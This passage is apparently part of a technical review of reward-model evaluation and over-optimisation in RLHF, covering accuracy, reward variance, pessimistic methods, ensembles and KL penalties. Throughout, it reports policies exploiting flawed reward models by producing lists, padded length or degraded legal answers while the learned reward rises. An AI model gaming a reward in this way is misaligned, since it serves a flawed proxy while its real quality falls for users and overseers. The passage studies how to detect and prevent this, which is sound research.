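Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n sampling with PPO directly. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. They measured the trained policy by the share of the attainable gain it achieved:

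$$\frac{V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{V(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - V(\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $V$ is the average true reward and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy trained on the true reward with the same settings. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solve the equations numerically, but there is a simple formula for best-of-n. A reward model with accuracy $a$ on noise-free labels achieves a share $\sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$ of the attainable gain, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The share is 45% at 65% accuracy, 71% at 75%, and 95% at 90%. Under these assumptions, a team would need to know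 only the accuracy, and harder optimisation would never reduce true quality. In their experiments, however, true quality fell sharply with some reward models and hardly at all with others of similar accuracy, so the errors were not just independent noise.

Accuracy matters less in recent work with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had either started from a different model than the policy or been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

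In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing a response. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed. The reward model used in the run that collapsed had more often chosen the right response for the wrong reason, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. On one benchmark, it did this in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other model.

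Lai and colleagues then gave reward models credit only for correct verdicts whose stated reasons matched a reference. This score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, some of them trained specifically to give better reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The method also doesn't work for reward models that output only a number.

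### Whether the scores separate the policy's own responses

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor guide for training, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower that of the rest. If nearly all of the policy's responses get the same score, these probabilities change little.

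One theorem shows that the time needed to increase the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. This applies to both the true reward and the learned one. If $v$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on training time rises tenfold. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a clearly higher score to one good response. A third shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly identical scores to another's.

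Rescaling the scores fixes the problem only when all the gaps between them are too small. It doesn't help when the reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy rarely gives.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. Five of the six had been trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth ranked all responses correctly, but the gaps between its scores were deliberately reduced. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and accuracy on other models' responses −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

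The negative figures partly reflect the artificial sixth model, and they don't mean accuracy is harmful. Variance mainly affects how fast reward rises. Early in training, some learned rewards produced faster gains than the true reward, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

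*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) extends this work by examining which mistakes affect training. It proves that errors on responses the starting policy rarely gives have little effect over a short run, because policy-gradient updates scale with a response's probability. This qualifies the three-response example. With a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients, the first update under model B pushes up response 1 about twice as fast as response 3. True reward therefore rises at first under model B and falls under model A. Response 3 becomes dominant only later, so a short pilot run would favour model B.

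They also prove that underrating a mediocre response can speed up training. If that response is much more common than the best one, a correct score draws the policy towards it and can leave training stuck there for a long time.

Shang and colleagues used these results to design a more lenient accuracy measure, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

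| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Correlation of accuracy with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labelling pairs for DPO | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | A handful | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
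| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient, one pass | −0.51 to −0.28 |

The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but the pattern is consistent with the example. In best-of-n and in Frick and colleagues' use of DPO, the reward model scores only samples from the starting model, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to score samples from the policy as training changes it.

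### Choosing prompts the reward model can score

A team can also reduce the damage from a reward model's weaknesses by choosing which prompts to train on. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers did this when training a 106-billion-parameter language model. They began with stages whose rewards are hard to cheat, such as checking a maths answer, and trained against a learned reward model last to limit the language model's exposure to a reward it could exploit.

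The team considered prompts from three preference datasets and first scored the stored responses with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between preferred and rejected responses, at 6.65 points, and HH-RLHF had the narrowest, at 4.18. HelpSteer3 therefore looked the most promising, but in trial runs the reward model couldn't reliably score responses to the dataset's more complex instructions. Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts about following detailed instructions or using software tools were also unsuitable.

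The team used a filtered version of HH-RLHF because the unfiltered version harmed coding and instruction following. Filtering removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and left 75,815 prompts. Training used only the prompts, so the dataset's noisy labels did not matter. The team also subtracted a length penalty from positive scores. The win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark judged by another language model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

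Breaking the reward model's scores down by domain would have revealed part of the problem in advance. Its average on RewardBench 2 is 78.4%, but it scores 94.0% on safety and only 50.0% on precise instruction following. Chang and colleagues don't give figures for the rejected prompt sets, so the case shows how to make the decision but little about how much it improves results.

### Checks to run

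The first check is the reward model's accuracy on fresh responses that the policy generates from its training prompts before training begins. About 400 labelled pairs give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. To compare two reward models, a team only needs to label the pairs that the models rank differently. If the rankings differ on 15% of 1,000 pairs, 150 labels are enough to compare the models' accuracy on the whole set.

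The evidence for testing a reward model on the policy's own responses is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor guides and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in sampling test responses from the policy, and found that the quality of the responses mattered more. In their PPO experiments, the most predictive tests compared a very good response with a middling one.

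Random pairs are also a slow way to find rare, overrated responses. In the three-response example, only 2% of random pairs include response 3. But if we draw 256 samples and take the one model B scores highest, we get response 3 92% of the time, and one human label is enough to reveal the mistake. A team should therefore have people compare the reward model's highest-scoring responses with ordinary ones, and repeat the check on samples from the policy during training.

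A second reward model is a cheaper way to check for over-optimisation between rounds of human labelling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes measuring over-optimisation by the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out model's score. The two scores need a common scale, and the second model should be trained on different data, since models trained on the same labels can share a bias. Chang and colleagues tracked reward on separate prompts, but they used the reward model they were optimising, which can't reveal whether the policy is exploiting that model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores because mean scores miss discrepancies among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Ensembles can also make disagreement between reward models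 part of the training objective.

Length is the easiest bias to test. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that uses only length, and it picked the correct program in 31% of coding pairs. If the longer response wins 60% of comparisons, a model that always picks the longer response is 60% accurate overall, but its accuracy is 100% on the pairs where the longer response won and 0% on the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups reveals the bias. Another test is to pad a response without adding information and see whether its score rises.

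The same approach works for style. A team can add bullet points, an apology or a more confident tone to a response without changing its content, then compare the scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses with apologies highly. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests sensitivity to style and to subtle content errors, and reward models that did better on it also made better best-of-n choices in coding and maths. In robotics, a constant reward is another useful baseline.

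Calibration is how closely predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies. It is less useful for choosing between reward models. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-n outcome and 0.06 with the PPO outcome, although *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate.

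Once these checks have ruled out the weakest candidates, a team should run short training trials with the rest, using the real policy, prompts and optimiser. It should save several checkpoints and have people or an independent judge compare them, because a policy that looks good after a few hundred steps may not yet have begun producing the responses that the reward model overrates.

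## Allowing for uncertainty in the learned reward

Even a reward model that does well on these checks will give some responses high scores on little evidence. Pessimism allows for this during policy training by judging each policy by its lowest plausible reward given the comparisons, so a high score has little influence unless the data support it.

### Scoring a policy by its worst case

A pessimistic learner first forms a confidence set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any function in $\mathcal R$, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

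Comparisons determine only gaps between rewards, so the learner measures each policy's reward from that of a baseline policy $\pi_b$. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of $\pi$ under $r$, the worst-case lead and the chosen policy are

$$\underline{G}(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)\big\}, \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \underline{G}(\pi).$$

In the earlier example, annotators compared A with B 1,000 times and A with C once, and C's lucky win gave it an infinite fitted score. Suppose the confidence set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which is the usual 95% rule for a single gap, and the baseline always gives A. In the worst case, B's lead over A is −1.14 and C's is −1.76, while A's lead over itself is 0. The pessimistic policy therefore gives A, which is the best of the three.

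If the set contains the true reward, the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the baseline, because the baseline's own worst-case lead is 0. Its regret also has a simple bound. Let $G(\pi)$ be the true lead of $\pi$ over the baseline. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$,

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi) = \big[G(\pi^*)-\underline{G}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\underline{G}(\pi^*)-\underline{G}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\underline{G}(\hat\pi)-G(\hat\pi)\big].$$

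The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\underline{G}$. The last bracket cannot be positive either, because a policy's worst-case value cannot exceed its true value. Only the uncertainty about the comparison policy remains, so the regret no longer depends on how well the data cover the learned policy.

### A problem on which the greedy policy fails

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues compute the worst case directly. Let $v_\pi$ be the average features of $\pi$ minus those of the baseline, and let $f$ be the bound on the estimation error given earlier. Then

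$$\underline{G}(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top v_\pi - f\sqrt{v_\pi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}v_\pi}.$$

The square root is essentially the feature-based coverage measure $C_{\text{lin}}$, so poorly covered policies receive a larger penalty. The regret is at most $2f$ times this square root evaluated at the comparison policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case once $n$ is large.

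They also construct a problem on which greedily maximising the fitted reward fails. It has four responses and true weights of $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$. Annotators compare response 1 with response 2 $n-1$ times, compare response 2 with response 3 once, and never see response 4. The table shows the results for $n = 10{,}000$ if response 2 wins its single comparison with response 3. The fit limits the length of the weight vector to 2, as in the paper, and the worst cases use the 95% rule.

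| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Worst-case lead over response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The many comparisons of 1 with 2 measure the weight on the second feature, which is also the gap between 4 and 3. But only one comparison gives any information about the first feature. Response 2 wins it with probability 27%, and the fit then gives that feature a large positive weight. The greedy policy chooses response 1 and loses a full point compared with response 4. Its expected regret stays near 0.27 however often annotators compare 1 with 2. (Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives a more cautious figure of at least 0.1, and their proof assumes more than 500 comparisons.)

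The pessimistic policy chooses response 4, and its regret shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. With far fewer than 1,500 comparisons, the data are often insufficient to distinguish 4 from 3, so the policy stays with 3, but its regret is then only 0.1.

This success depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues use response 3 as the baseline here, but their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which would belong to response 1 or 2. If response 2 is the baseline, the uncertainty about the first feature penalizes responses 3 and 4 instead. The pessimistic policy then chooses 1 or 2 whichever way the single comparison goes and loses about a point every time, whereas the greedy policy loses that much only 27% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but only for a policy as good as response 2, which is the worst of the four. A team should therefore choose a baseline that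 it would be content to deploy, even if other responses are more common in the data.

### General reward functions

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, extends the idea to any class of reward functions. It fits a reward by maximum likelihood, keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the maximum, and chooses the policy with the largest worst-case lead over a baseline across the functions it kept.

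If the class contains the true reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret against any policy $\pi$ is at most

$$c\,C_r(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = 2+e^{R}+e^{-R}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $N$ is the effective number of reward functions in the class, $R$ is the range of the rewards, and $C_r(\pi)$ is the error ratio that Zhan and colleagues use to measure coverage. This guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which policy the data cover.

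Zhan and colleagues found earlier that good coverage at each step is not enough when people compare whole sequences, although it is usually enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a reward for every step.

A two-step task shows why. The learner picks left or right at each step, and the data contain only the sequences left–right and right–left, in equal numbers. Each action appears half the time at each step, so a policy that always goes left has a per-step coefficient of 2. Either every left move earns one point and every right move earns nothing, or the reverse. Both recorded sequences earn one point under either reward, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either sequence, and the labels can't be used to tell which direction is better. If the data included the reward at each step, one sequence would be enough to tell.

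FREEHAND's last step is hard to compute. A neural reward model's confidence set can't be listed or described as a simple shape, so finding the worst reward for a single policy can take a training run, and the worst reward changes whenever the policy does. If the dynamics of a robot or game are unknown, the learner also needs a confidence set for them. Instead of a hard limit on fit, Zhan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to reduce the policy's lead over the baseline, with a penalty for fitting the labels less well.

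Practical methods simplify the confidence set, the search for the worst case, or both. A chi-squared penalty and an added supervised loss can also make a method pessimistic without an explicit confidence set, by limiting how far the policy moves.

### A separate penalty for each response

The simplest set gives each response its own interval. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, let the reward of $y$ lie anywhere within $\kappa(x,y)$ of its estimate. The worst case is then the bottom of every interval at once, and the optimal policy is

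$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y))/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In principle, a team can reweight a finished DPO policy's responses to account for uncertainty without retraining. The correction can be severe, because an extra 0.5 of uncertainty makes a response about 150 times less likely relative to the others when $\beta = 0.1$.

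Ahmed and colleagues calculate $\kappa$ from a graph whose edges count how often annotators compared each pair. Separate intervals for each reward ignore any correlation between their errors. In the example with A, B and C, the method fixes the average reward at zero, so uncertainty about C also widens the intervals for A and B. A's penalty is half as large as C's, although A appears in all 1,001 comparisons. The difference between the two penalties is therefore only a third of the uncertainty in the gap between A's and C's rewards.

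In a gridworld with uneven comparison counts and twice the usual randomness, robust DPO earned an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. The language-model experiment is much weaker and provides little evidence about whether the method works for text. Calculating $\kappa$ requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the responses, which is rare in free text, so Ahmed and colleagues used an ambiguity score based on the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. On HH-RLHF, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a preference accuracy of 0.58 with or without the reweighting. The gap in log-probability grew from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting, whereas under the theory pessimism should usually shrink such gaps. As described, the score also seems to be the same for both responses to a prompt, in which case it would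 cancel when the probabilities are normalised.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble replaces the confidence set with several reward models trained on the same comparisons. How it combines their scores determines how pessimistic it is. Suppose four of five models give a strange response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give an ordinary response a score of 1. The strange response ranks higher by mean (2) or median (3), but lower under more pessimistic rules such as the mean minus one standard deviation (0) or the minimum (−2).

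Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times. A "pretrain ensemble" combines models from different pretraining runs, while a "finetune ensemble" combines models that share a pretraining run. Each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make a minimum or median across the ensemble meaningless, so they also trained the models to give the two responses in each pair scores that sum to roughly zero.

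Within each size, the models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but disagreed on new responses. On both summarisation and helpfulness, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, even on responses they all overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the largest reward models to rank samples from a 770-million-parameter summarisation policy. They measured how often the chosen summary scored higher than one from the original policy when a larger T5 model judged both.

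| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

The mean usually did as well as any other rule, or nearly as well. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summarisation, and the minimum was worse overall. Since the mean isn't pessimistic, much of the benefit probably came from averaging out individual errors.

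Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the data. The evaluator's score often fell during training against single reward models, but with pretrain ensembles it fell only for the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM-2 showed more over-optimisation, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the reward models' errors. These results are less favourable to ensembles than the results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used synthetic labels.

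All members of the ensemble shared some errors. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. All the members had learned from the same examples and extrapolated in the same direction, so they agreed even where the data left the reward uncertain. The minimum over five such models can be far higher than the minimum over all the rewards that fit the data.

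### Distilling a family of reward models

One way to get more useful disagreement is to build it in. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy so that the gaps in its implicit reward match the gaps in an explicit reward model's scores. For one reward model $r$, the loss is the average over pairs of

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

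This needs no new labels, and its targets are finite even when every annotator prefers the same response.

The pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and takes the reference policy as the baseline. For a single reward $r$, the largest possible lead over the reference policy, after the usual KL penalty, is

$$\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

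The pessimistic solution is therefore the optimal policy for the reward in the family that requires the smallest departure from the reference policy. This requires the family to include averages of its members. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely, and one reward favours the first by a point while another favours the second by a point. Leaving the reference policy unchanged gives the best worst case, and this is optimal for the average of the two rewards but not for either one alone.

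In practice, Fisch and colleagues use five reward models. For each batch of data, they train the policy to match whichever model is closest to the policy's current implicit reward, with an added penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The closest model can differ between batches, so the method only approximates the worst case.

They tested it on summarisation, with PaLM-2-XS as both policy and reward model and another reward model in place of human judgement. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Each family contained five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method did significantly better than DPO and IPO, and the five-model family generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from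 a single reward model did best.

The five-model family worked because its members made different mistakes about length. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often followed reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no gain. A team that wants this benefit therefore has to guess which bias matters before it trains the reward models.

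### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) search for the worst case while the policy trains. Their main method, P3O, uses a preference model that predicts the winner of each pair directly. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a Bradley–Terry reward.

With general preferences, the policy is trained to win as many comparisons as possible against an opponent policy, and straightforward pessimism can lead it to give responses that the data don't support. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, and the data contain no comparisons with response 3. If the opponent always gives response 3, the worst case is that response 3 beats every other response, and the policy can avoid losing only by giving response 3 too. Gupta and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the pessimistic policy gives response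 3 half the time.

They fix this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. Let $C$ measure that coverage, and let $\varepsilon$ bound the average disagreement between plausible preference models on the data. The resulting policy then wins at least $\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ of its comparisons with any covered policy. With $C = 4$, guaranteeing even a 45% win rate requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.00016.

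P3O replaces the restriction on the opponent with KL penalties and uses a moving average of earlier policies as the opponent. It trains the policy to win more comparisons while training the preference model to make the policy win fewer, with a penalty if the preference model departs from its original fit on the data. The method maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

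The experiments covered summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and helpfulness, with 8-billion-parameter models. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses. On both tasks, P3O and PRPO beat DPO and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and didn't get worse with further training. On helpfulness, REINFORCE turned nearly every response into a list. Responses from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA, a self-play method without pessimism, were 40% to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. Gemini preferred Nash-EMA's responses in direct comparisons, but strongly favoured the pessimistic methods when asked to value conciseness as well.

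On summarisation, P3O and PRPO produced summaries about as long as the preferred ones in the data. An adversary may do better than an ensemble because it can change the reward for whatever the policy has begun to exploit. For example, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, so a reward model could score lists much lower and still fit the labels well, but an ensemble of five fixed models may not include one that does this.

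These experiments don't test the restricted opponent. Gupta and colleagues set its extra penalty to zero because the reference policy was already close to the source of the data, and they tested the restriction only on problems with three responses. It helped there when the rarely sampled response was bad, but methods without pessimism could do better when that response was good.

### Three objections

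Pessimism can be too cautious. Fisch and colleagues point out that if the family of plausible rewards is too large, almost any change looks bad under one of them, and the policy stays close to the reference. The sets used in the theory are often that large. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, the bound allowed errors larger than the widest possible gap, so a set of that size would exclude almost nothing.

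Teams can, however, choose the strength of pessimism by having people compare the resulting policies, rather than use the theoretical size. Targeted caution can also let a policy move further from the reference policy than a general penalty would. In Gupta and colleagues' summarisation experiment, P3O and PRPO ended up further from the reference policy than REINFORCE did, as measured by KL divergence, yet produced better summaries. Caution is still a disadvantage when the data are accurate about a rare response, and nobody can know in advance how often that will be.

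A more serious objection is that a confidence set usually accounts only for the error from having too few labels. Eisenstein and colleagues criticise analytically computed sets, including Zhu and colleagues', for this. If annotators consistently favour long answers, or the reward model can't represent what they want, more labels shrink the set around the wrong reward. If every reward in the set is linear in length, pessimism won't stop the policy from choosing the 150-word summary in the earlier example, even though readers like the 100-word one best.

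The best remedy is to add rewards to the set that make different mistakes, as Fisch and colleagues did for length, or to use an adversary with enough freedom to find such rewards. This works for biases that someone has thought of, or that the data neither support nor rule out. It can't correct a bias that the labels consistently support. That requires new evidence, such as comparisons between responses of equal length.

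Using several reward models takes more compute than using one. A pretrain ensemble of five needs five pretraining runs, then five scores for each new response. Finetune ensembles avoid the extra pretraining, but in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test they gained only 2.0 points, compared with 4.7 for pretrain ensembles. Fisch and colleagues' method reduces the scoring work because it uses fixed pairs, so a team can compute each model's scores once in advance. P3O and PRPO train one preference or reward model instead of five, though they also need a frozen copy of it and a moving average of the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained T5 models, so anyone who can use models of that size can skip the pretraining.

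A team could instead spend the money on one larger reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation data, the T5-XXL evaluator was 79.5% accurate, compared with an average of 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. But reward models from different pretraining runs still disagreed as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, so size alone may not solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't train a policy against the T5-XXL model, so it is unclear whether it would have done better than five smaller ones at a similar cost.

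## Limiting how far the policy moves from the reference policy

Pessimism lowers a response's estimated reward when the data leave that reward uncertain. The KL penalty is a simpler safeguard that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Whether it works depends on how far the policy can move before its true quality falls, and on whether KL divergence measures the kind of movement that lowers quality.

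### How true reward changes as the policy moves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons that the large one had labelled. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. True reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

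$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement.

The formulas imply that a team can miss the ideal KL divergence by a factor of two and still keep most of the peak gain. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy keeps 95% of the peak gain at half the ideal KL divergence and 92% at double the ideal. The whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the ideal. Best-of-$n$ is more sensitive, keeping 91% at half the ideal and 83% at double, and its gain disappears at four times the ideal.

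Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms). KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different optimisation methods.

Direct methods show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using three direct methods and seven values of $\beta$. Win rates fell once the KL divergence was large enough, and they fell soonest for the smallest model. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

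More recently, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries labelled by a reward model. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as its KL divergence from the reference policy grew.

A policy can get much worse while its reported KL divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model against an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, yet the logged KL divergence reached only 0.007. If these figures measured whole responses, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much any probability can change for a given KL divergence, would allow accuracy to fall by only about 8 points, so they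 are probably per-token averages. Over a 500-token response, 0.007 per token adds up to about 3.6 nats.

### Choosing β and the stopping point

In theory, setting $\beta$ is equivalent to limiting KL divergence. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this limit a "KL budget". *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty also has the highest learned reward among all policies with no more KL divergence than its own.

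Suitable values of $\beta$ don't transfer well between projects, because $\beta$ is measured in units of reward. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the same $\beta$ is only half as strong. Published comparisons differ accordingly:

- *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values and got the best results with the middle one, 0.03.
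- *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) found that 0.01 beat both 0.001 and 0.05 in a variant of DPO.
- *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) got the highest true rating from 0.002, the smallest value it tried, using online DPO. The smoothed KL divergence was still below 1 at that run's peak, so the run may have been too short to show over-optimisation.

KL budgets don't transfer reliably between models either. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters performed best at almost the same KL divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, at similar KL divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely while models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

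As a rough guide, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to a bound derived by Aouad and colleagues, extra KL divergence stops helping beyond about $\log(1+2pM)$ nats, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. For 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 12.2 nats if $p = 1$ and 7.6 if $p = 0.01$. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested their theory with best-of-$N$ and sample reweighting, without training a policy. Training also changes a policy in ways unrelated to reward, and these changes add KL divergence, so a trained policy may need a larger budget than the formula gives.

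Stopping training early can replace part of the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, increasing the penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance from the reference policy but did not change the true reward, so its effect was like that of stopping sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

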